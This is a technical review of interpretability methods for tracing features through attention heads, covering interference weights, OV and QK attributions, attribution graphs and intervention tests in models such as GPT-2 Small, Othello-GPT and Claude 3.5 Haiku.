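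Poor labels make a real effect harder to detect, because a correct pair of features looks like nonsense when a label is wrong. Even an accurate label may describe only when a feature is active. Liu and Deng argue that such labels leave out what the feature does to the model's computation. They found that the average cosine between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors was about 0.8 in most layers of Gemma-2-9B, but only about 0.55 in some early layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was well below the Gemma values. The head receives only the decoder vector, so the further apart the two vectors are, the less a label based on when the feature is active reveals about what enters the head.

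### A larger survey with ablations

Liu and Deng's weight-based survey of features is much larger and includes several checks that the post lacks. They found the tokens that each feature promotes, and also compared its encoder vector with the embedding to find the tokens that activate it. In the Gemma 2 models, which use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the two methods gave similar results across the layers.

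Llama-3.1-8B has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and comparing features with each gave different results. Early features rarely promote a coherent group of tokens, but many of them responded to recognisable input tokens. An early feature can therefore look meaningless in a list of the tokens it promotes and still have a clear meaning.

To check their automatic criteria for coherence, Liu and Deng showed the top five tokens of each feature to another language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, without revealing how the criteria had classified the feature. For each model and comparison, they used 1,000 features that passed all three criteria and 1,000 that failed all three from each of eight layers. The average agreement was 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Blind rating was good practice, but leaving out features that passed only some of the criteria made the task easier. The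 check also tested only whether the tokens belong together, so it doesn't show whether a label is correct.

Their attention experiment concerns the QK circuit, so it shows where features attend, not what heads write. For each head, they calculated the attention score between every pair of features and applied a softmax across the whole dictionary. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, its top ten keys received more than 95 per cent of its attention. They called a feature a key hub if it received, on average, more than 25 per cent of the attention of the ten queries that attended to it most. About 54 per cent of features in Gemma-2-9B were query specialists, compared with 10 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B.

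A softmax over the whole dictionary is unrealistic, since only a few features are active at any position in a text. Liu and Deng therefore removed individual features while the model was running. In 93 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer, removing a query specialist changed the predicted head's attention pattern more than removing a comparison feature did. The median ratio between the two effects ranged from 43 to 2,161 for query specialists and from 9 to 37 for key hubs.

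These results show that weights can predict what happens on real text, but the ratios may be too high. The two features in each pair had decoder vectors of similar length and were active at the same position. But Liu and Deng chose the position where the query specialist or key hub was most active, and the comparison feature only had to be active there. Removing a feature subtracts its decoder vector multiplied by its activation, so removing the comparison feature probably made a smaller change.

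A similar experiment for the OV matrix would remove an input feature and measure the output feature that the table predicts. The comparison features should have similar activations and gains but small predicted weights.

### Interference weights

A weight can pass every statistical control and still have nothing to do with how the model works. The cause is interference, which a head can't avoid if it has to handle enough features. A matrix $F$ of rank at most $r$ satisfies

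$$\sum_{m,k} F_{mk}^2 \;\ge\; \frac{(\operatorname{tr} F)^2}{r},$$

where the trace $\operatorname{tr} F$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. Take a head of rank 256 that copies each of 16,384 features with a weight of 1. The squares of all its weights must add up to at least $16{,}384^2/256$, or about 1.05 million, but the copying weights account for only 16,384 of this. More than 98 per cent of the total therefore comes from weights between different features, and a typical one is at least 0.06 in size. This would be true even with a perfect dictionary. A head can copy 256 features without any interference, but not 257.

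The harm this does depends on which features are active together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) measures the interference between two SAE features as the dot product of their decoder vectors times the average product of their activations. Features that overlap heavily but are never active together don't interfere with each other. Training therefore does little to separate them, and their large weight stays in the table.

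In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) demonstrated the problem in small networks whose correct weights were known. They reused the network $\text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$ from *Toy Models of Superposition*. Its task is to reproduce its input, so the correct table of weights has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The network's actual table is $W^\top W$. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, this table also contained many non-zero weights between different features, called interference weights. When they trained a second network from a different random start, the diagonal weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

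In this simple network, the largest weights are mostly the correct ones. For a case that looked more like real language models, the researchers trained networks to imitate a more complicated set of connections between 128 features, using 16 dimensions. The correct weights and the interference weights then overlapped in size, so no threshold could separate them. The researchers had to search for settings that produced this overlap, and it didn't persist when they trained the networks to convergence. They ask readers to treat the note like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. The note shows that a weight's size can be an unreliable guide to whether it is correct, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

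One of their definitions doesn't require knowing the correct weights. They delete a single weight from the table and measure how the network's loss, or average prediction error, changes. If the loss stays the same or falls, the weight is interference. Testing weights one at a time can miss weights that matter only in combination. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) instead learns a ranking of all the weights and tests the network with only the top-ranked ones. On a toy problem of this kind, with 128 features, its ranking separated interference from the other weights better than the other methods tested, and removing the lowest-ranked weights lowered the network's loss.

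### Interference in a trained language model

Turner, Wu and Batson found the same effect in a transformer trained on ordinary text and code (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026). The model has one layer, four heads and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out the roughly 331 million weights connecting tokens, positions, features and output scores, including those through the OV matrices. Because the model has no normalisation layers, these weights reproduce its computation exactly, apart from the transcoder's errors.

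The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output token raises the score of "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. The weight connects two plain tokens without passing through a head or the transcoder, so neither a bad dictionary nor a wrong label can explain it.

To sort the useful weights from the rest, Turner and colleagues measured two things. A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in loss when they remove it. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight $w$ from a source token to an output token, the effectiveness is

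$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p\,(1-p)\big],$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives the output token and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the text. For a connection through a head, $s$ is the head's total attention to the source token. A large weight therefore has little effect if the head rarely attends to its source, or if the output token is always very unlikely at the positions where it does.

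The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the strongest weights from "IN". Plausible capital-letter continuations such as "T" and "E" ranked higher when the weights were sorted by effectiveness instead of size. Across the whole model, nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, while those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70 per cent of weights increased the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.4, and worked much better than removing the smallest weights.

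Large weights are sometimes informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were for pieces of Chinese characters, and ranking by effectiveness barely changed the list. But the size of a weight doesn't show whether it is misleading.

In another example, a feature that is active at line breaks in code hardly depended on token position overall, because two contributions almost cancelled. The feature received large direct weights from token positions, but attention carried position information to it with the opposite sign. A table for either path alone would have made the feature look much more dependent on position than it was.

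Even a perfect filter would leave many weights to interpret. Turner and colleagues estimate from a random sample that 2.43 per cent of the weights provide 90 per cent of the total benefit. That is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that a better choice of features would help more than a better filter. Their model was very small, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models.

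### Weighting by how often features occur together

Measuring the helpfulness of every weight is too expensive for a large model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cheaper correction based on which features are active together. If $V_{mk}$ is the weight from feature $k$ to feature $m$, and $f_k$ and $f_m$ are their activations on a text, the two corrected weights are

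$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(f_m>0)\,f_k\big]\,V_{mk} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_m f_k]}{\mathbb{E}[f_m]}\,V_{mk}.$$

The left expression averages the contribution of $k$ over all positions, counting it as zero where $m$ is inactive. The right one gives more weight to positions where $m$ is strongly active, because weak activations often have no clear meaning.

In an 18-layer model, many of the largest raw weights for a feature that promotes the names of games connected it to unrelated concepts. After the correction on the right, far more of the top connections made sense, but some had tiny raw weights and ranked high almost entirely because the features often occurred together. Related features tend to appear in the same texts, so a corrected list can look convincing even if the model barely connects the features. The raw weight is therefore worth reporting next to the corrected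 one.

These formulas cover features at the same position that interact directly through the residual stream. For a head, $f_k$ becomes the amount of the feature that the head collects from earlier positions, $\sum_j A_{ij} f_k(x_j)$. Computing this sum requires running the model, so the result no longer comes from weights alone.

Both corrected weights can miss suppression. If a head switches off the social-equity feature whenever it reads mathematics, that feature is inactive where the suppression occurs, so both weights are zero. For connections to features, Turner and colleagues avoid this by calculating how active the output feature would have been without the weight. A suppressing weight then counts if removing it would switch the feature on.

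Ameisen and colleagues also had success with a simpler remedy, studying fewer features. When they restricted one table to features active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-digit addition problems, most of the remaining connections made sense. Someone studying how a head handles weekdays could similarly keep only the features that are active on dates. If 200 features remained on each side, the table would shrink from 268 million pairs to 40,000. The largest cosine expected by chance would fall only from 0.12 to about 0.09, but it would be feasible to check every label by hand.

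## Tracing features through heads on real text

A table of feature-to-feature weights covers every pair of features, including pairs that never occur in the same text. To see what a head does on a particular text, researchers run the model, record how active each feature is and how much the head attends to each position, and multiply the weights by these numbers. This gives the OV attribution, the part of an output feature's activation that comes from a given input feature through a given head.

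### From weights to contributions

The feature-to-feature weight came from a sum that He and colleagues derive for a fixed text. The OV attribution is a term of that sum. For input feature $k$ at position $j$ through head $h$, it is

$$A^{h}_{ij}\;\frac{f_k(x_j)}{s_j}\;\; e_m^\top W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, d_k .$$

A feature's contribution through a head is zero if the feature is inactive at position $j$ or if the head gives that position no attention. The table for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B in *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* leaves out activations and attention, so a pair can top the list even if the head never attends to positions where the input feature is active.

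As a made-up example, suppose a head reads "Monday," and contributes to a feature for "Tuesday comes next", and that the normalisation scale is 1.

| Input feature | Weight | Activation | Attention | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations, at "Monday" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Comma, at "," | 0.5 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Monday, at "Monday" | 0.4 | 5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Capital letter, at "Monday" | −0.25 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

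The equations feature has the largest weight but contributes nothing, because the text contains no equations. The "Monday" feature is third by weight and contributes 1.2 to a total of 1.0, or 120 per cent. Its share exceeds 100 per cent because some of the other terms are negative.

Attribution removes feature pairs that don't occur, but it can't remove interference. If two unrelated features are active together and the head connects them by accident, the weight between them still changes the output feature's activation, so the attribution correctly counts it.

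### A circuit in a board-game model

He and colleagues tried the method on Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a move flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the player's own. The model has six layers, 1.2 million parameters and a 128-dimensional stream. Its only input is a list of moves, so it must infer the state of the board from them. Earlier studies found that it represents each disc as "mine" or "the opponent's", not as black or white. At each position in the list, "mine" refers to the player who has just moved.

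The researchers picked a random game and took the feature that was most active in the output of the third attention layer after move 8, which was White's. The feature describes six tiles, some of them White's and some Black's. Its three largest contributors came from three different positions and together accounted for all six tiles:

- A feature at move 6, also White's, marked a tile as "mine". The tile was still white at move 8, so the head could copy the information unchanged.
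- At move 7, Black's move, a feature marked three tiles as "mine". From White's point of view these are the opponent's, so their description had to change on the way.
- A feature at move 8 marked a tile that White had just flipped as "mine", and the head copied this too.

Head 5 carried the first and third contributions, and head 2 carried the second. In each case, that head accounted for 105 to 113 per cent of the input feature's contribution through the layer, and the other heads had almost no effect. The researchers guess from the attention patterns that head 5 attends to the player's own moves and head 2 to the opponent's.

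This division of labour would make sense. An OV matrix performs the same linear operation wherever its head attends, so it would be convenient for one head to copy "mine" and another to turn "mine" into "the opponent's". If the heads do work this way, sending the "mine" features for other tiles through head 2 should turn them into "the opponent's", which one could test on the weights alone. He and colleagues don't report such a test, and they say their analysis covers particular inputs, not the model in general.

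The three contributors also account for only a small part of the feature's activation. Most of the other contributors have the same or a similar meaning, which the researchers attribute to redundant features. They estimate that about 1,000 features are active at each position, even in this small model.

### Dictionaries on the outputs of heads

Othello-GPT's heads were easy to separate, but in a language model one usually has to find out first which head is responsible for an output feature. Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on mixed value vectors, and each feature in these SAEs has one slice per head. The SAEs offer two ways to find the responsible head.

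One uses only the weights. If $d_{m,h}$ is the slice of feature $m$'s decoder vector that belongs to head $h$, the head's share is

$$\frac{\lVert d_{m,h}\rVert}{\sum_{h'} \lVert d_{m,h'}\rVert}.$$

The other method uses real text. Before its threshold is applied, the feature's activation is a sum over heads, where each term is the dot product of that head's slice of the encoder vector with its mixed value vector. Each mixed value vector is a sum over source positions, so one can also see which earlier tokens contributed to the activation. Splitting the residual stream at those tokens into dictionary features then gives OV attributions.

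The weight-based share takes little compute but depends on the arbitrary scale of the value vectors. Doubling a head's value matrix and halving its output matrix would not change the head's behavior, but a dictionary would probably give it a larger share.

Kissane and colleagues studied one feature of a two-layer model in detail. It activates when a token that was earlier followed by "board" occurs again, as when "black" returns after "blackboard". Over 10 million tokens, one induction head, 1.6, explained 94 per cent of the variance in the feature's activation. Most of the variance came from "board" at the source position, and for strong activations the share was over 99.9 per cent. The head therefore copies "board" from its earlier position, as an induction head should. The feature depends on that earlier occurrence, not just on "board" being likely. When a text ended in "chalk", the model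 confidently predicted "board", but the feature didn't activate unless "chalkboard" had already occurred.

They then used the weight-based share to look for similar features. Head 1.6 had a share of at least 0.6 in 586 features. For each, they found the token whose score the feature raises most and checked on 200 texts whether the feature was active only where that token had already followed the current one. By their criterion, 450 of the 586 features passed, compared with 3 of 500 features in which the head's share was below 0.1. They call the procedure crude, but the difference is large enough to show that the slices' lengths can predict a feature's behavior on text.

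Some features draw on several heads. Three heads each contributed more than 10 per cent of the variance of a feature for being inside a question that starts with "Which". The source positions were still informative, since more than half of the variance came from earlier "Which" tokens, and over 95 per cent did when the feature was strongly active.

### How many heads do one thing

For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features with the highest weight-based share. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that at least 90 per cent of the heads are polysemantic, meaning they perform two or more unrelated functions.

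The estimate could be too high or too low. A head's second function might appear only after the first ten features, so some of the 14 may be polysemantic too. On the other hand, whether features are related depends on how abstract a description one accepts, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed heads with a single function because they didn't recognise what the features had in common. They also deliberately looked at features that come mostly from one head, so the survey provides little evidence about functions that several heads share.

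The researchers checked one head, 10.2, without using a dictionary. Its top features suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text and also helps complete web addresses. They built a set of texts for each task and removed the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 10.2 hurt performance the most on both tasks.

The features also helped to distinguish two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5, that had seemed redundant. The top features of 5.1 were mostly active after repeats of two or more tokens. On random repeated sequences, 5.1's average attention to the expected token rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 as the repeats got longer, while 5.5's was already 0.7 for short repeats. In this case, features of the heads' outputs led to a correct guess about where the heads attend, which an OV matrix alone could not have provided.

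### Following a feature through two heads

We can continue an attribution backwards by finding which earlier attention layer wrote the residual-stream feature a head read, and then which features that layer's heads read. Kissane and colleagues built a tool that does this for GPT-2 Small. On the text "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She", it traced a feature at "She" to the end of "Amanda", where one active feature stood for names ending in "anda" and another for "Amanda" itself. The tool can't trace features through MLPs, because they aren't linear.

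They also traced features forwards, through the OV matrix of one head and into the attention score of another. The example is Wang and colleagues' sentence about John and Mary, which ends with "John gave a drink to". Before the name movers copy "Mary", other heads carry information about the repeated name to the end of the sentence, which affects where the name movers attend. If $d_k$ is what a feature from layer 5 adds to the stream, and $d_n$ is a feature at one of the names, the strength of the connection is

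$$\big(W_O W_V\, d_k\big)^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, d_n,$$

where $W_O$ and $W_V$ belong to head 8.6, which carries the information, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to the name mover 9.9. This is the forward test with another head's attention as the readout.

The important layer 5 features represented a repeated name that had previously come either before or after "and". If the name had come after "and", they lowered the name mover's attention to that position, and if it had come before, they raised attention to the other name, which is the right answer. Eight pairs of features explained 62 per cent of the variance in these attention scores over 100 prompts. Terms involving the dictionaries' reconstruction error explained about 15 per cent.

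Wang and colleagues had known that the model used positional information here, but not what kind. To test the new explanation, Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of the relevant attention layers in the original run with outputs from other sentences. When those sentences had different names and extra text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", the model kept 93 per cent of its preference for the right name, measured relative to setting the outputs to zero. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", it kept 43 per cent.

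### What a graph with fixed attention hides

An attribution graph extends this kind of tracing to a whole model. Each node is an active feature at some position, and each edge shows how much one feature contributes to another. In the graphs Ameisen and colleagues introduced, transcoders replace the MLPs and the attention weights keep their values from the run, so every edge is linear. An edge between two positions sums over all the routes through attention heads that connect them.

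*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains why such a graph can miss the most important step. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly shows a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but this explains very little because the graph doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

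Summing over heads can also hide why a model answers similar questions differently. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the graph shows edges from fairly general features at "banana" to a feature at the colour word. That feature represents a plausible property in the "yellow" prompt and a statement that doesn't fit in the "red" prompt. The inputs differed somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the different results. The results differed because different heads were involved. One set attended from "yellow" to "banana" and wrote the plausible-property feature, while another attended from "red" to "banana" and wrote the mismatch feature.

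Separating the heads is difficult if the features are several layers apart. In a model with 16 heads per layer, information that crosses five layers can pass through any one head or bypass them all in each layer, which gives $17^5$ or about 1.4 million routes, even without counting the positions it could visit on the way. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training dictionaries on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each route then passes through at most one head, and the contribution of head $h$ to an edge is

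$$f_k(x_j)\; f_m(x_i)\; A^{h}_{ij}\;\; d_m^\top W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, d_k .$$

They call this the head loading. It resembles the OV attribution but uses the output feature's decoder vector instead of its encoder vector, and also multiplies by the output feature's activation. The two activations are the same for every head, so heads on one edge differ only in attention times weight. Because the loading uses the decoder vector, overlapping features can get credit for each other, as they can with cosines. Another drawback is that edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question.

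To explain why a head attended where it did, Kamath and colleagues split the attention score in the same way. The score depends on the stream at both positions, so it becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = \sum_{q,k} f_q(x_i)\, f_k(x_j)\; d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_k + \text{terms for biases and leftovers}.$$

On this account, the heads processed "Aunt Sally" in two steps. First, a group of heads attended from "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it, because features for first names matched features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". Their OV matrices turned "Aunt" into "the last token was Aunt". Then other heads attended from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", partly because they attend more strongly to names in general and partly because they do so for the names of aunts and uncles. Their OV matrices turned "Sally" into "say Sally". Both OV operations copy the input but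 give it a different role in the output.

Another way to include heads in a graph is to use dictionaries trained on attention outputs. *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary notes by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at the same company, reports that these were moderately useful because their features show in which layer and at which position attention acted. But the features were often similar to those already in the graph, or easy to guess from them. Different heads can also supply the same feature on different prompts, and the feature doesn't explain why any of them attended where they did.

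### Three heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) start from a head and look for texts on which it is active, whereas a graph starts from a prompt. Their tool shows where a head attends across a large sample of text and separates the QK and OV contributions for any chosen pair of positions. The features come from a dictionary of 10 million, trained with a relative of the SAE.

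The first case is an induction head that works on rhymes. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hadn't occurred before. The most important query-side feature, for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, matched a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The main OV contribution went from "the current token is a newline" to "say newline", exactly as in a head that copies literally, so the inexact matching happens entirely in the QK circuit.

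Testing only the OV matrix would not reveal that this head has anything to do with rhyme. Sending the newline feature through it would give the predicted result, but so would sending it through an ordinary induction head.

A second head helps to answer multiple-choice questions by attending to positions with a "correct answer" feature, and its OV matrix copies the answer's label. When Luger and colleagues looked at ordinary text, none of the examples on which the head was most active were multiple-choice questions. The head was also active on sentiment classification and on dialogues between two speakers. In every example they examined, the OV matrix copied the content at the attended position. The features that determined where the head attended differed each time, but they followed a common pattern in which the key-side feature marked something as relevant and the query-side feature indicated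 that it was about to be used.

To test whether these were one function, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for features that ended up nearby. Several other features for relevant content did, even though they were almost perpendicular to it in the residual stream. Their best guess is that the head has a single, very general function. They aren't fully convinced, because they looked at only a handful of examples and don't have a description of the function precise enough to be proved wrong.

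The third head seems to attend to things that don't belong together. Each of 185 sentences listed five cities and placed them all in the same country, but one city was foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The head's query and key matrices create this preference. In the residual stream, a country's vector is slightly similar to those of its own cities, with a mean cosine of 0.17. After these matrices are applied, the mean cosine is −0.47 for the country's own cities and close to zero for foreign ones.

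On ordinary text the head was harder to understand. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The word has nothing to do with countries, but a feature for Zambia was active there. Luger and colleagues traced this feature to an earlier head, which attended from "a" back to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity. The earlier head's OV matrix wrote the Zambian features that the later head's keys read.

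To test the explanation, they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. That is well above 0.08, so whether the country matches matters, but it is also far below 0.87, so something about Ivory Coast or its tokens must matter too. Many of the head's other examples didn't clearly fit the pattern, and some weren't about places at all, so the researchers think the explanation covers only part of what the head does.

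### Missing pieces in the sum

Most of these findings rest on a few texts. An attribution is exact for the positions and features it covers, apart from what the dictionary misses, but it doesn't establish how the head behaves on other inputs. Luger and colleagues also studied a head that links the two tokens of a year such as 1776. Attributions on single examples gave no indication that this head attends strongly only for years up to 1986.

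The leftover $\varepsilon_j$ that a dictionary fails to rebuild appears in the sum as

$$\frac{A^{h}_{ij}}{s_j}\; e_m^\top W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, \varepsilon_j,$$

a contribution with a size but no meaning. In the "Aunt Sally" example this did little harm. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues could trace the answer to a "correct answer" feature at "1945", but they couldn't work out in detail how the model had computed that feature, because leftover terms hid the inputs from other positions. They had chosen dictionaries on the residual stream partly for this reason. With the alternatives they tried, errors built up from layer to layer until leftovers dominated the attributions.

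A better reconstruction isn't always an improvement. With a low penalty on active features, the leftover shrinks because more features are active at once, which makes the sum harder to interpret. He and colleagues suspect they set the penalty too low for Othello-GPT, where their dictionaries rebuilt the activations almost perfectly but about three quarters of the features were never active. Kissane and colleagues' dictionaries have fewer active features, often under 20 at a time. When the researchers replaced a layer's attention output in GPT-2 Small with its reconstruction, the model kept between 76 and 99 per cent of the layer's benefit, measured by how much worse it predicted text with the output set to zero. They note that zero may be too harsh a comparison, which would make these percentages look better than they should.

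Holding attention fixed causes a different problem. Splitting the score into pairs of features explains why a position scored highly, but a head's attention also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Kamath and colleagues have the other positions' scores but no automatic way to find which ones mattered. Luger and colleagues also studied one pair of positions at a time, so they would miss a head that attends to one kind of word if it is present and to another kind otherwise.

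An attribution also doesn't give the effect of removing a feature, because the removal could change the head's attention too. In the rhyme example, the line break after "dream" both supplies the newline that the head copies and attracts its attention. Other heads can also change where they attend. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature in the keys of the heads that find "Sally", the model stopped predicting "Sally", but they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all its heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many, probably because later heads otherwise compensate by attending to "Sally".

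## Do the predictions hold on new inputs and under intervention?

An attribution explains what a head did on a text the model has already processed. Predicting which output features the head will write on a new text is harder, and predicting how the model will respond to a change in one feature is harder still.

### Predicting output features from rules

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* reports a prediction test on the heads of GPT-2 Small. The researchers trained a separate 2,048-feature SAE on each head's mixed value vectors, so every output feature belongs to a single head. The input features came from existing dictionaries of 24,576 features for the residual stream.

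Because these dictionaries take the head's output before $W_O$ is applied, the weight from input feature $k$ to an output feature with encoder vector $u$ is $u^\top W_V d_k$. The product $d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K d_k$ measures how strongly a position with feature $q$ attends to a position with feature $k$. If both numbers are positive, the output feature should be active when $k has appeared earlier and $q$ is active now. The researchers call this a skip-gram rule. One feature in the first layer follows such a rule, with "If" appearing earlier and "then" appearing now.

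There are about 600 million possible pairs of $q$ and $k$. For each output feature, the researchers kept the 100 input features with the largest weights and paired each with the 100 query features that attend to it most. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs in two ways. The first multiplies the input feature's weight by the strength of the query feature's attention to it, without using any text. The second uses gradients on a small set of training texts to estimate how much each pair matters.

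They then predicted that an output feature would be active whenever at least one of its top rules applied. Precision is the share of these predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of active cases that the rules predict. The researchers report that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well, but the paper shows precision and recall only as graphs. Ranking by gradients gave higher recall with few rules, but lower precision. Features in later layers needed more rules and still had lower scores.

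The test was fairly easy. For each feature, half of the texts were those that activated it most, and the other half were random texts that did not activate it. The researchers acknowledge that random texts seldom resemble the activating ones, so such texts seldom reveal that a rule is too broad.

For example, suppose the rules apply to 40 of 50 texts where the feature is active and to 5 of 50 where it is inactive. Precision is then 89 per cent and recall 80 per cent. Now suppose the feature is active at one position in a thousand in ordinary text, and the rules make errors at the same rates. In a million positions, they would find 800 of the 1,000 active cases and raise 99,900 false alarms, so precision would fall below 1 per cent. Random inactive texts may be a fair sample of ordinary text, but 50 are too few to measure a false-alarm rate that has to be far below 1 per cent.

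### When other tokens decide the outcome

Some of the failures come from attention. One first-layer feature is active at the end of web addresses, and its main rule is that "://" appears earlier and the current token is "com". The feature stays inactive on "http://twitter.com" because "twitter" takes attention away from "://". The token "com" attends more strongly to "twitter" than to "://", with scores of 0.097 and 0.079 between the features, and attention weights have to sum to one. A table of OV weights wouldn't show this effect, since the weight from "twitter" to the feature is only −0.007, against 0.119 for "://".

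To see how large this effect can be, suppose that "://" has an attention score of 3 and ten other tokens have a score of 0. The softmax gives "://" a weight of

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + 10} \approx 0.67.$$

If we add one token with a score of 4, the weight on "://" falls to $e^3/(e^3 + 10 + e^4) \approx 0.24$. Its contribution drops by almost two thirds, even if the OV matrix maps the new token to zero.

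The researchers call this an absence rule, because the output feature partly encodes that "twitter" is missing. To find more cases, they took the best rule for each output feature and searched for a third feature, a distractor, that attracts more attention from the same query but has a negative weight. They estimate that over a quarter of output features in the first layer have a distractor, and that a majority do overall. Distractors found in the weights also occurred in practice. Between 5 and 25 per cent of the texts that matched a rule also contained its distractor, and the output feature was weaker on these texts on average.

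For features in the first layer, they also put the distracting word at the start of texts that matched a rule. This weakened the output feature, and adding more copies of the word weakened it further. A neutral word in the same place would be a useful control, since any extra token takes some attention and shifts the positions of the others.

The researchers also found a few features that depend on counts. One in the first layer tends to be stronger when "games" has appeared several times. The OV matrix maps each "games" to much the same vector, so the effect of the count must come from attention. If the head divides its attention equally among $n$ occurrences of "games" and one other token that contributes nothing, "games" receives $n/(n+1)$ of the attention, which rises from a half to three quarters as $n$ goes from one to three.

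Skip-gram rules also assume that the head copies the same feature that attracts its attention. The researchers give a counterexample, an output feature for "the previous token was an adjective". For this feature, the head would attend based on position but write based on the word's meaning.

The OV matrix alone can only predict what a head will write if it attends to a given token. A fair test of that prediction would use the attention weights recorded on each new text. A failure would then point to a problem with the OV matrix, the dictionary or the label, because the attention weights would be correct.

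### Changing only the value input

Even an accurate prediction can rest on a correlation. A "Monday" feature often occurs together with features for dates and schedules, and the head might be responding to any of them. To test whether it responds to the "Monday" feature, one has to change that feature and leave the others alone.

In a value-path intervention, one adds the feature's decoder vector $d$ at strength $\alpha$ to the head's value input but not to its key input, and holds the attention weights and the normalisation scale at their original values. The head's output at position $i$ then changes by

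$$\Delta_i = \frac{\alpha\,A_{ij}}{s_j}\; W_O W_V\, d.$$

When a feature's direction $d$ is added to the head's value input and the attention pattern is held fixed, the change in the head's output has a cosine of 1 with the predicted vector $W_O W_V d$, apart from rounding. The same is true of a random $d$, so the match is not evidence of what the feature means. The comparison is still useful because a mismatch reveals a transposed matrix, normalisation weights applied twice, or a head paired with the wrong value matrix.

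The informative part comes after the head. Let $F$ be something one can measure later in the model, such as the activation of a "Tuesday" feature or the difference between two token scores. If $\nabla_i F$ is the gradient of $F$ with respect to the stream at position $i$, a small intervention changes $F$ by approximately

$$\sum_i \frac{\alpha\,A_{ij}}{s_j}\; (\nabla_i F)^\top\, W_O W_V\, d.$$

The OV matrix determines only the last part of this expression. The gradient depends on the later layers and on the text. If the head's output went straight to the unembedding, the gradient would be the row of $W_U$ for the token in question, and the formula would reduce to the token-score readout. Gould and colleagues tested only that direct route with their digit swaps.

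*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) uses a first-order estimate of this kind, but warns that because a real edit isn't infinitely small, its full effect also depends on how the gradient changes between the original and edited activations. The paper also points out that how a model responds to the activations that occur in natural texts need not determine how it will respond to an edit. A feature can therefore be strongly associated with a behavior even if changing the feature has little effect on that behavior.

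If adding "Monday" to the value input activates a later "Tuesday" feature, the route through the head can produce that effect. If removing "Monday" where it naturally occurs weakens "Tuesday", the model was using the route on that text. This conclusion is more specific than Elhelo and Geva could draw from setting whole heads to zero. Both experiments need a control, such as a different feature scaled to change the head's output by a vector of the same length, because a large enough change in any direction will disturb a model.

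### Releasing the constraints

After measuring the value-path result, one can let the rest of the model respond in stages. The normalisation scale is the easiest constraint to release. Suppose the vector at the source position has length 10 and we add a perpendicular feature at strength 5. The new length is 11.2, so everything else the head reads there shrinks by about 11 per cent, and the new feature contributes about 11 per cent less than predicted. The scale may vary little on natural text. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found that the scales in GPT-2 Small stayed close to their average on a set of similar prompts, though an artificial edit could move them further.

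The next step is to let the feature into the keys as well. Let $a$ be the attention that the head pays to the source position and $y$ what it writes from there to some output feature. If the edit changes them by $\Delta a$ and $\Delta y$, the contribution changes by

$$a\,\Delta y + \Delta a\,y + \Delta a\,\Delta y.$$

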